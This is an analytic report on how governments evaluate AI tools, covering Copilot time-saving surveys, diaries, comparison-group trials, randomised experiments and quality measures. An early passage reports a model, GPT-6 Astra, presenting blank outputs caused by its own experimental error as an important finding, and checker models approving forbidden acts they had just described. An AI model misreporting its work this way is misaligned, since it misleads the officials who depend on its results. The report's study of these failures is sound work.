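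The evidence is much weaker for tasks in which the model has to work out what is wanted. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and marked the results by the standards they apply to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the marks, but every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had handed it in. The researchers had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates it. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and again none met the employee standard.

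The failures are often hard to spot because the work looks finished. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the blanks as an important finding about those models. An official who read only the conclusion would have no reason to doubt it. A similar error in a government office might be a report that claimants in one region rarely appeal, when the appeals file had failed to load.

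Discretion is the other persistent weakness, and a serious one for government. In *CoworkerBench* the agents passed only 61.3% of the organisational checks on keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly, and the professionals did about as badly. The most common failure on these checks was revealing a secret while refusing to share it, as when an official tells a caller "I can't discuss the investigation into your neighbour". Raising the models' reasoning effort cut failures to do something required by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

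Barres and colleagues tested whether other models could catch such mistakes by asking five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed days. Often the model described the forbidden act and approved of it. Checking worked much better when the model was given the specific rules for each task. Its rulings then matched the consensus of human reviewers 97.8% of the time. A department that wants a machine to check its letters would therefore have to write down, for each kind of letter, what the reply must not promise or reveal. Much of that is now unwritten and known only to experienced staff.

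## Asking staff how much time they save

A benchmark shows what a model produces when someone other than the user has chosen the task and written the instructions. To find out what happens when officials use a model on their own work, governments have mostly given the software to some staff for a few months and then asked them how much time it saved.

The organisers give staff licences, wait for them to get used to the tool, ask them in a questionnaire how much time it saves, then average the answers and scale the average up to a year. Some evaluators instead ask staff to keep a diary of each task they did with the tool, how long it took, and how long they think it would have taken without it. Either way, the saving depends on the worker's estimate of how long the work would have taken without the tool.

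Asking staff how much time they save is cheap, reaches thousands of people and covers tasks that evaluators would not think to test. Errors can occur at every step, and the published trials give enough detail to estimate how much some of these errors matter.

### The cross-government Copilot trial

The Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 staff for the last three months of 2024. Twelve organisations took part, including the Home Office and Companies House, and each committed to at least 1,000 licences. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey, a response rate of about 36%.

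The evaluators calculated the headline figure from one question about how much time Copilot saved on an average day, with answer bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". They replaced each band with its midpoint, except the top band, which they counted as 60 minutes. Suppose one official ticks the lowest band, another 5 to 15 minutes, a third 30 to 60 minutes, and a fourth the highest band (the two middle bands are invented for this example). They count as saving 2.5, 10, 45 and 60 minutes, an average of 117.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 29 minutes.

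The real replies averaged 26 minutes. Converting the bands to minutes probably distorts this average only slightly. The midpoint rule counts someone who saved nothing as saving 2.5 minutes, but only 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, so this adds less than half a minute to the average. Counting the top band as exactly an hour lowers the average, because everyone in that band claimed to save more than that.

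The evaluators then scaled the 26 minutes up to a year and got 13 days. The figure fits a year of about 222 working days of 7.4 hours (444 minutes):

26 × 222 ÷ 444 = 13 days

These are working days, so they amount to more than two and a half weeks. The government's press release called them "nearly 2 weeks", which would be right only if they were calendar days.

Scaling up assumes that people would go on using Copilot as they did in the first three months. By the end of the trial, use had fallen from its peak by 5% in Word and 10% in Outlook, which suggests that some early use was curiosity. But some users said they would gain more as they got better at writing requests. Three months is too short to tell which effect would be larger.

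Staff also estimated that they saved 24 minutes on drafting documents, 19 on creating presentations and 9 on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings. These add up to 52 minutes, twice the daily figure, because few people do all three in a day.

### Who volunteers and who answers

A tool that saves an enthusiast half an hour may save a reluctant colleague no time, so the average time saved depends on how many of each are in the sample.

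The Department for Business and Trade is unusually open about who took part in its Copilot evaluation. It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff, balanced by grade and part of the department. It asked all licence holders, apart from the analysts running the evaluation, to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, and volunteers wrote 82% of them.

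Roughly 246 of the 700 volunteers (about 35%) and 54 of the 300 randomly chosen staff (about 18%) returned a diary. Most volunteers did not return one, even though they had agreed to take part in the evaluation as a condition of getting a licence.

The department decided not to reweight the results, because volunteers and randomly chosen staff were about equally satisfied with Copilot. This is weak reassurance, because 54 diaries are too few to reveal a moderate difference, and the department's listed comparisons of the two groups cover satisfaction, training and the number of tasks recorded, but not the time saved.

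The cross-government survey has a similar problem, because the people who answered it were keener users of Copilot than the people who didn't. Of those who answered, 39% said they used Copilot several times a day and only 2% had never used it. In the usage logs, about a fifth of licence holders had not used it once in the previous 30 days.

We can put rough limits on the effect. If the 12,885 people who didn't answer had saved as much as those who did, the average over all 20,000 would be 26 minutes. If they had saved nothing, it would be:

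26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 9 minutes

The second case is surely too pessimistic, since many users who didn't respond must have saved some time. If the inactive fifth saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the active respondents, the average would be about 21 minutes. A department that pays for 20,000 licences needs to know the average across all 20,000, not just among survey respondents.

Enthusiasm for AI can also make a study underestimate its benefit. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, runs experiments in which software developers do some of their tasks without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more developers now decline to take part because they don't want to work without it. Those who still take part probably gain less from the tools than those who decline, so the measured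 benefit is too low. Government trials that give everyone the tool avoid this problem, but trials that take it away from some staff may soon face it. In the cross-government trial, 82% of respondents said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

### Guessing the time without the tool

The daily question is hard to answer accurately. An official has to remember what they did with Copilot, guess how long each task would have taken without it, and average the time saved over all their working days, including days when they didn't use it. Many people probably just think of a day when the tool helped.

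The usage logs of the Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations in the cross-government trial, allow a rough check of the reported saving of 26 minutes a day. Users there averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Drafting the minutes of a meeting might save that much, but rewording an email would not. This slightly overstates the saving needed per action, because it doesn't account for leave or part-time work and because survey respondents used Copilot more than the average licence holder. Even so, saving 26 minutes a day would require a small number of uses to save a lot of time each.

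Respondents may also leave out the time they spent checking. The department's diary had one question about how long each task took with Copilot and a later one about how the time spent on quality assurance compared with usual. Someone filling it in quickly could easily have given only the drafting time for the first. Checking can take up most of the task. In the Australian Government's Copilot trial, some staff read through everything the tool produced because they feared invented facts.

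### Correcting for unused output and new work

A diary needs less guesswork than a survey because officials estimate the time saved on one task at a time, soon after doing it. In its diary, the Department for Business and Trade also asked officials whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task that week without a Copilot licence. Most surveys leave out both questions.

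If the official used the output for a task they would have done anyway, the department calculated the saving as the estimated time without Copilot minus the time with it. If the output went unused, or the task existed only because of Copilot, the department counted all the time spent as a loss.

Suppose an official makes three entries in a day:

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Estimated minutes without | Raw saving | What happened | Corrected saving |
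|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a parent | 15 | 30 | 15 | Sent the reply | +15 |
| Summary of a report | 5 | 30 | 25 | Did not use the summary | −5 |
| Slides for a team meeting | 20 | 40 | 20 | Would not have made slides otherwise | −20 |
| Total | 40 | 100 | 60 | | −10 |

The raw figures show an hour saved, but the official's day has become ten minutes longer. The unused summary took five minutes, and the official still had to read the report. The slides took 20 minutes, and the official would not otherwise have made any, so the 40 minutes they would have taken by hand is irrelevant.

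The correction is right about time, and other evaluators should copy it. But it gives new work no value, although some of it may be useful. The slides, for example, may have helped the team understand the plan better. The diary also asked about "this week", so an official who would have done the task the following week should have answered no. The correction then treats the postponed task as unnecessary, which makes the saving look too small.

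### What the diaries recorded

Staff recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot. The evaluators removed a few where the answers were clearly wrong, for example because somebody had typed minutes into a box meant for hours, or had lumped several tasks together. That left 1,411. The table gives the average saving per use, in hours:

| Task | Uses | Raw saving | Corrected for unused output | Corrected for unused output and new work |
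|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Searching for information | 56 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 81 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Asking simple questions | 124 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
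| Reviewing code | 17 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Other | 83 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Writing emails | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summarising emails | 152 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

(Staff also checked their own writing 88 times. The department gives only the corrected saving for this, 0.1 hours.)

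The time saved on drafting barely changes, because officials mostly used the drafts and would have had to write the documents anyway. The time saved on editing falls from 1.7 hours to 0.4, almost entirely because of new work, as many people evidently polished documents they would otherwise have sent as they were. Most of the savings from brainstorming and data analysis also disappear.

The department did not publish a daily total, but one can be calculated from the table. Multiplying each corrected saving by the number of uses and adding the results gives about 610 hours across the 300 diaries. That is about two hours per person for the week, or roughly 25 minutes per working day. The same calculation with the raw figures gives about 55 minutes per day, so the correction removes more than half of the claimed saving.

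The 25 minutes is close to the cross-government figure of 26, but the match is weak evidence. Nobody corrected the 26 minutes for unused output or new work, and judging by the diaries, doing so would reduce it a good deal. The department also warns against comparing its results with those of other departments, which used different methods.

The reported savings were also uneven. On the department's chart of the raw data, they cluster around zero for every kind of task, with a minority of entries at many hours. A few people who reported saving half a day account for much of the average, and most officials reported gaining less than 25 minutes a day.

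### Watching eleven people work

Because staff may misjudge their own savings, the department also observed eleven of them doing set tasks in early 2025. Three people with Copilot and three without analysed a fictional dataset in Excel and made a PowerPoint slide about it. Another three with Copilot and two without compared two reports and wrote an email about them. An analyst marked the results blind, from 1 to 5.

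Copilot gave its best results in summarising. Its users took 12 minutes 37 seconds on average, against 41 minutes 34 seconds for the others, and the users' summaries were more accurate (4 against 2.5). The saving was about half an hour, while the diaries showed a raw saving of 1.6 hours for summarising research. The test had to fit into an hour, so it could not have reproduced a saving that large.

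Data analysis took longer with Copilot (25 minutes 1 second against 20 minutes 33 seconds), and the results were less accurate (1.5 against 2.7). For this task, the diaries showed a saving of 2 hours before correction and 0.6 hours after it. Copilot users finished the PowerPoint task nearly eight minutes sooner than non-users, although the diaries showed no saving for it. They scored 1.5 for accuracy, while non-users scored a perfect 5.

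In the observed tasks, emails took only 13 seconds less to write with Copilot. The department describes this as similar to the small saving in the diaries, but the diary saving was 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. The observed emails took less than eight minutes to write without Copilot, so a 12-minute saving on them was impossible. The diary emails may have been longer, or people may overestimate how long they take to write one.

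The department's results don't support its conclusion that the sessions show similar trends to the diaries and that bias had only a small effect on the reported savings, since two of the four tasks contradicted the diaries. Nor do they show that the diaries were wrong, because two or three people per group is far too few. In a group of two, one person who takes 20 minutes longer than usual raises the average by ten minutes. The department rightly asks readers to treat the sessions with caution. The design was good and would have been worth repeating with a hundred people.

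### Redbox

The same department also tested its own version of Redbox, an assistant that began as a tool from the government's Incubator for AI. According to the Department for Business and Trade's public record, staff could upload documents to it, ask questions about them and have them summarised. The department's *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* (Laing, 2024) described promising early outcomes in November 2024, a month before the formal trial began.

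The Redbox trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025. *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), the evaluation by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, came out on 28 September 2026. It covers the tool's benefits and difficulties and what staff thought of AI. The start of the trial overlapped with the end of the Copilot pilot, which complicates any question about time saved. An official with access to both tools might compare a day with Redbox to a day with Copilot, while another official might compare it to a day with neither.

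The evaluation appeared 18 months after the trial ended. By then the department had already replaced the tool and had itself been replaced by a new ministry. The Department for Business and Trade's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) describes the tool's successor, DBT Assist, which offers staff tools for particular jobs instead of an empty chat box. One checks submissions (papers that ask a minister for a decision), and another gathers information on companies. The department made the change because it found that the most valuable tools are built for a specific professional context. The Copilot diaries are consistent with this, since they showed a large saving on drafting and almost none on several other tasks. A tool for one job may also be easier to evaluate, because officials are more likely to know how long that job used to take.

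### Australia, programmers and Pennsylvania

Other trials report much larger savings, and the main reason is what they average over.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity*, part of its evaluation of the Australian Government's 2024 Copilot trial, asked staff how many hours a day the tool saved on each of nine activities. Staff reported 1.03 hours for summarising, 0.99 for first drafts, 0.94 for meeting minutes, 0.76 for searching, and less for each of the other five. The nine figures add up to 6.3 hours, which would be most of a working day.

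The agency says the figures are probably an upper limit on the time saved, because they assume that staff do each activity every day. The number of respondents also varies by activity, from 735 for summarising to 393 for writing code, so each average covers a different group.

The bands are also a problem. The agency's explanation of its method gives 0, 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12 hours as examples. If these are hours per day, as the question implies, anyone who ticked 1 to 4 is counted as saving 2.5 hours on that activity, and 9 to 12 hours is longer than a normal working day. Elsewhere the agency reports the share of staff who saved at least half an hour, which doesn't fit these bands. The order of the activities is probably informative, and it largely agrees with the British diaries, but the hours are too unreliable to use.

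The agency asked whether Copilot ever made work slower. Between 3% and 7% of respondents said it had added time, depending on the activity, with the highest share for slides. The question is useful because a survey can't record lost time if its answers start at zero. The lowest answer in the cross-government trial was "none or less than 5 minutes", so an official whose work Copilot slowed by ten minutes a day would have counted as saving a little time.

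The British government has also tried AI coding assistants, with more than 1,000 staff in 50 departments and agencies. Markson, in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, reports a saving of 56 minutes a day, or 28 working days a year on the same conversion as before. Although the headline says "per official", the figure applies only to officials who write software, a small part of the civil service. Programmers can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. According to Fortune, 16 experienced developers in an earlier METR experiment predicted that AI would cut their task times by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer. Those developers used tools from early 2025. Newer tools are much better, but they also make time harder to record, as Becker and colleagues found with developers who run several agents at once. If three agents work for an hour while the developer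 reads email, it is unclear how many minutes the developer spent on each task.

Pennsylvania's state government gave ChatGPT to 175 employees and reported in 2025 that they saved an average of 95 minutes a day on the days they used it. At the Department for Business and Trade, about 30% of licence holders used Copilot on a given working day. If Pennsylvania's employees had used ChatGPT as rarely, their average saving over all working days would be 95 × 0.3 ≈ 29 minutes, close to the British figures. They may have used it more often, but the example shows how reported savings of 95 and 26 minutes could reflect similar experiences.

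| Trial | People | Reported saving | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service, Copilot | 7,115 replies from 20,000 users | 26 minutes a day | Everyone who answered, on an average day |
| Department for Business and Trade, Copilot | 300 diaries from 1,000 licences | About 25 minutes a day corrected, 55 uncorrected (worked out from savings per task) | Everyone who returned a diary, over one week |
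| Digital Transformation Agency, Copilot | 393 to 735 replies per activity | 0.4 to 1.0 hours a day per activity | People who answered for that activity, as if they did it daily |
| UK coding assistants | More than 1,000 staff | 56 minutes a day | Staff who write software |
| Pennsylvania, ChatGPT | 175 staff | 95 minutes a day | Only days on which staff used the tool |

Three of these trials tested the same product, so differences in the software can't explain much of the gap between them. Before using any of these numbers, a department should find out whether the average includes people who rarely open the tool, and whether anyone subtracted the time staff spent on output they threw away. None of the five estimates comes from comparing users with similar staff who lacked the tool. The Department for Work and Pensions made that comparison and found a smaller saving of 19 minutes a day (Markson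 2026, *Copilot trial*).

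## Comparing staff with and without the tool

An evaluation with a comparison group measures similar staff who didn't have the tool, so it doesn't have to rely on users' guesses about how their day would have gone without it. How similar the two groups are depends mostly on how the organisers decide who gets the tool.

### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

The weakest design compares the same staff before and after they get the tool. Suppose a team takes 30 minutes per letter in spring and 24 in summer, after it gets a drafting tool. The tool may have saved six minutes per letter, but the summer letters may also have been simpler, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

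Adding matched non-users, meaning staff without the tool who do similar work, deals with changes that affect everybody. If a similar team without the tool went from 32 minutes to 29 over the same months, evaluators can subtract its improvement:

saving = (30 − 24) − (32 − 29) = 3 minutes

Difference-in-differences compares the change in users' results with the change in non-users' results, so it needs measurements from before the tool arrived. Without them, evaluators can only adjust for known differences between the groups afterwards, as the Department for Work and Pensions had to. With either method, users may differ from non-users in something nobody recorded, such as enthusiasm. This is likely in government trials, where licences usually go to volunteers or, as in the trial that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency evaluated, to staff nominated by their agencies.

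In a staggered roll-out, every team gets the tool, but on different dates, and the teams still waiting serve as the comparison. This is a fair test if the order is random, or at least unrelated to how much each team stands to gain. Even then, standard methods can give the wrong answer because they partly use teams that already have the tool as a comparison, as the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon explained in 2021. Suppose Team A gets the tool in January and saves 10 minutes per letter by March and, with practice, 20 by May. Team B gets it in April and saves 10 minutes per letter by May. Both teams sped up by 10 minutes between March and May, so comparing them makes it look as if the tool did nothing for Team B. Comparing each team only with teams that don't have the tool yet avoids this error.

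Random assignment is the strongest design. If enough people take part, the groups with and without the tool will be alike on average in everything, including enthusiasm. However, people assigned to work without the tool may use ChatGPT instead or drop out. Organisers can also randomise tasks, so that each person uses the tool for some and not for others. This needs fewer people, but it tempts them to leave out tasks they would hate to do by hand.

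### How many people a small saving needs

People differ a lot in how long they spend on the same kind of work, and a small saving is hard to see against those differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a saving at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly:

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ saving)²

The standard deviation measures how much staff differ from one another. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives realistic numbers from a randomised experiment with Copilot on 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Before the experiment, the workers averaged 11.65 hours a week on email, with a standard deviation of 6.81. With that standard deviation, a trial would need 16 × 6.81² ≈ 740 people per group to detect a saving of an hour a week, and nearly 3,000 to detect a saving of half an hour.

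Three things change this number in practice:

- Measurements from before the trial reduce it. If each person's email time before and during the trial has a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier figure cuts 740 to about 270.
- People who don't use the tool increase it. If only 40% of licence holders save an hour and the rest save nothing, the average saving is 0.4 hours and the trial needs about 4,600 people per group.
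- Drawing lots for whole teams, which stops users from helping colleagues in the comparison group, also increases it. With teams of ten whose members are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), 740 becomes about 1,400.

### The Department for Work and Pensions trial

The Department for Work and Pensions compared Copilot users with matched non-users. It gave 3,549 licences to central office staff on a first-come, first-served basis, often after a manager or colleague put them forward. Jobcentre staff got none. In February 2025 the department surveyed all the licence holders, and 1,716 replied (48%). In March it invited 9,300 staff without licences, sampled to match the users' grades and business areas, and 2,535 replied (27%).

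The evaluators measured how long people spent each day on eight routine tasks, including writing emails, searching for information and scheduling meetings. They turned each answer into minutes by taking the lower end of its band, so "15 to 30 minutes" counted as 15, and averaged the eight tasks. Their model was, in effect:

time per task = a + b × (has a licence) + c × (grade, age, job and other characteristics) + error

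In this equation, b is the difference between users and non-users who are alike in the listed characteristics. The evaluators estimated it jointly with equations for job satisfaction and for people's satisfaction with the quality of their own work. The method, seemingly unrelated regression, allows the unexplained parts of the three equations to be correlated. That can make the estimates more precise, but it can't correct for unmeasured characteristics.

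The department reported a saving of 19 minutes a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 22. It also published a saving for each task, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. These add up to 155 minutes and average 19.4. The 19 minutes therefore looks like the average saving per task, not the total per day, so comparing it with the Government Digital Service's 26 minutes would probably be misleading.

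If we take the model literally, Copilot saves each user about 155 minutes a day, more than a third of a 7.4-hour day. Asked how much time Copilot saved them per day, 30% of users said more than an hour, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30. Counting the top band as an hour and the others at their midpoints gives an average of about 37 minutes. Comparing users with non-users should not give four times the saving that enthusiastic users claim, so the two groups probably differ in ways other than Copilot use.

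The model estimates that Copilot saves 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, but in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries hardly anyone used it for scheduling, and those who did saved no time. This too suggests that the groups were different to begin with, which is the usual reason for an apparent effect on a task that the tool is hardly used for.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether it controls for people's interest in AI. With no controls, the saving is 10 minutes. Controlling for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health gives 11 or 12 minutes, and adding interest in AI raises it to 19. The evaluators suggest that keen staff may spend longer on these tasks anyway, for instance because they like refining their emails, so they should be compared with equally keen non-users.

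That is possible, but the department asked users about their initial interest after they had used Copilot for months, and the evaluators acknowledge that the experience may have influenced the answers. If a user who was mildly curious in October remembers in February having been very keen, the model compares this user with non-users who really were very keen and who, according to the evaluators, spend longer on the tasks. This would make Copilot's saving look larger than it is. A saving of 10 to 12 minutes seems at least as defensible as one of 19.

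On a seven-point scale, users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users did, and the quality of their own work 0.49 points higher. Nobody else assessed the work, and users had a reason to answer generously, because the licences were due to end in March and 77% of users were extremely interested in keeping theirs. The evaluators mention this risk and say that self-selection may have led them to overestimate the benefits.

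They also deserve credit for fixing their analysis plan before collecting data and for publishing every version of the model, because few of these problems would otherwise be visible. But if more people wanted licences than could have them, the department could have drawn lots among the applicants, and differences in keenness between staff with and without the tool would hardly have been a concern.

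### An experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland

The clearest randomised evidence on public officials comes from a small study, *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), which tested 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its workforce. Staff chose one of two tasks, took a short test without AI to establish their baseline, and then entered a lottery for access to a tool based on GPT-4o.

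In the document task, 76 people were asked twelve questions about an insurer's annual solvency report, such as how the insurer outsources work. Two graders marked each answer from 0 to 4. In the data task, 67 people were asked for 40 figures from a large insurance dataset, and graders checked these against the correct values. The graders did not know who had used AI.

| Task | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
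|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Quality, 0 to 4 | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Documents | Minutes taken | 50 | 33 |
| Data | Correct figures out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data | Minutes taken | 32.5 | 33.5 |

On documents, then, AI users were 34% faster and scored 17% higher. On data they scored 12% lower and saved no time.

The 17% quality gap is less solid than it looks, because more than a third of it comes from one of the twelve questions averaged into the overall score. That question asked whether the report clearly identifies the roles of the board and its committees. A quarter of the people without AI answered with little more than "yes" or "no", which earned 0 or 1, while the tool tended to write a fuller answer. The AI group averaged 2.56 on this question and the others 1.14. The researchers say they would word such questions differently next time. The AI group did worse (1.10 against 1.93) on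 a question that required collecting information from across the report to describe the firm's business model.

The time saving on documents is more convincing because it is so large. With about 38 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only savings of about nine minutes or more, and it found a saving of 17. Participants recorded their own times without supervision, but writing down when a task ends is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken without AI. About a quarter of participants dropped out, which could bias the result if people who found the task tedious without AI were more likely to give up.

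The data result depended on the staff as much as on the tool. People with data skills mostly chose that task, and those without AI got over 90% of the figures right using a spreadsheet, which left little room to improve. Some AI users lost marks by leaving a word out of their question, such as asking for a firm's capital requirement instead of its capital requirement *ratio*, which produced the wrong number. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably do better on the data task. Still, a department that had tested the tool only on documents would have been badly wrong to apply the result to all its office work.

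AI helped weaker performers most on the document task. Among people in the bottom half of the baseline test, scores rose from 1.38 to 2.12 when they used AI. Part of this gain could be chance, because people who do badly on a short test tend to do better on the next one even without help.

### Caseworkers

Two American trials come closer to decisions about benefits. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, in which caseworkers used a chatbot to answer questions about programmes such as Medicaid (health cover) and SNAP (food assistance). According to its developer, Nava, the chatbot retrieves the programme rules and explains them in plain language. It improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, but caseworkers tended to use it less over time. The randomised trial alone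 would have shown how well the tool works when people use it, but not this decline in use.

The other trial studied adjudicators, the officials who decide claims. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared adjudicators with a control group and reports that generative AI may reduce the differences between adjudicators' decisions. Trials that compare only averages would miss this effect. If two officials decide identical claims differently, at least one claimant has received the wrong answer, even if the office's overall accuracy is unchanged.

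### Measuring email instead of asking about it

Microsoft's Copilot experiment used the software's own logs instead of surveys. Each firm assigned some of its licences by lottery, and Dillon and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, spent six months following the staff who did and didn't get one. The logs recorded when people opened emails, attended meetings and edited documents, but not what they wrote.

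Workers with a licence spent 1.29 fewer hours a week on email, or about 15 minutes a day. They replied to about as many conversations as before, so they did not seem to be neglecting their inboxes. Their time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. The researchers suggest that workers can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to change meetings, and few of those colleagues had Copilot.

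For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.56 hours a week. The method behind this figure takes the average effect of a licence and attributes it to the extra regular users whom the licences created, about 36% of the group:

1.29 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

This assumes that people who used Copilot less often gained nothing. If they gained something, the true figure for regular users is lower.

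Estimates from logs also depend on how email time is defined. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment with 56 firms, found that a licence saved only 12 minutes a week on email. It measured the time people spent reading messages. The later analysis measured sessions, which continue until the worker has gone 15 minutes without opening another email. Someone who reads a message, returns to a report and opens another message ten minutes later is counted as being on email the whole time. Workers with Copilot grouped their email into fewer sessions, so measured email time could fall by more than the time they actually spent on it. The later figure also includes writing replies, which the earlier one leaves out. The true saving is therefore probably between 12 and 77 minutes a week.

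Officials can draw only limited conclusions from this. Three of the 56 organisations in the earlier analysis were in government and public services, and the researchers published no separate result for them. Use also varied from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted their use better than their previous way of working did. One department's result may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

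Logs without a comparison group show even less. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates from usage data that 82% to 89% of the use of Copilot's chat window is for work, but the data don't show whether the work got done any faster.

### Developers who felt faster

METR's experiment on software developers is the best evidence that people can misjudge their own speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, then randomly decided whether the developers could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save time, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have spent 119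 minutes and thought they had spent 80.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the original study, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models do seem to speed developers up materially.

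Self-reports have meanwhile become much more optimistic. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. METR has tentative reasons to think such answers are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they had the earlier results in mind.

These studies do not show that language models slow officials down. Becker and colleagues say that several causes of the slowdown were specific to their setting, where expert developers worked on large, familiar projects with very high standards. A new official who has to look up every rule is in a very different position from those developers, while one who has handled the same kind of claim for ten years is more like them. The skilled data staff in Ireland were also more like the developers, and the tool did not speed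 them up either.

The doubt about self-reports does carry over to officials. The developers were doing real work and recorded the time they spent on each task, but were still wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered. Officials could be wrong in either direction, and surveying more of them would not help, because a larger survey reduces random error but not a shared misjudgement.

### When everyone already has a model

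Staff who work without AI are getting harder to find. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, just after its trial ended. If it repeated the trial now, it would be comparing staff on the paid version with staff on the free one, and would learn only what the paid licence adds. Microsoft's experiment already had a mild form of this problem, because workers in its comparison group could use ChatGPT.

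METR is considering alternatives including shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to set tasks that each person does either with or without AI. Set tasks probably suit government best, since an official is more likely to accept an hour without AI than six months. Departments could repeat the Irish experiment with several hundred people instead of 143 and choose the tasks at random. For a new tool, such as an agent that prepares whole case files, they could still give it to teams in random order and take the times from their case management systems, provided they start recording before the first team gets it.

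## Measuring the quality of the work

Times from a case management system show how fast officials decide claims, but not how well. A tool that halves the time is not worth using if it doubles the number of wrong refusals. Evaluators therefore also need to measure quality, using the same method for work done with and without the model.

### What good work consists of

A tool can improve one part of administrative work and damage another, so each part needs its own measure. For a benefit claim, the parts are roughly these:

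| Part | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The decision has the claimant's income, dates and circumstances right | Compare each stated fact with the evidence on file |
| Correct application of law | The official used the right rule, in the version then in force | Have a specialist mark the decision against the rules |
| Adequate reasons | The claimant can see from the letter why they lost | Ask someone who has not seen the file to explain the decision from the letter |
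| Consistency | Two claimants in the same position get the same answer | Have two officials decide the same file independently |
| Equal treatment | Sex, race or disability makes no difference unless the law says it should | Compare outcomes between groups, or change one detail in a file and run it again |
| Usable record | A colleague can take over the case next year | Ask another official questions that the record should answer |

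Ordinary marking, one file at a time, can easily miss unequal treatment. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems, compared with men's, when it summarised case notes. Someone who read only one woman's summary would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Deciding the same cases twice gives a minimum error rate. If two officials independently decide the same 100 claims and disagree on 15, at least 15 of the 200 decisions (7.5%) are wrong, unless the law allows either answer. Their agreement on the other 85 is weaker evidence that those decisions are right, because both officials may have made the same mistake.

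In some work the law leaves room for more than one answer. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) studied case notes from child welfare. Its agency co-authors explained that managers and frontline caseworkers can differ over which activities in a note are relevant, and that frontline workers can also differ among themselves. A model can't score well against a standard that the staff don't share, but its own judgments should still be consistent. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked models to rank homelessness cases by priority and found their judgments inconsistent when the files did not state the risks explicitly. Their rankings had little or no correlation with the official points systems, and sometimes a negative one. The models had no special training for the work, so the result is a warning about using them off the shelf.

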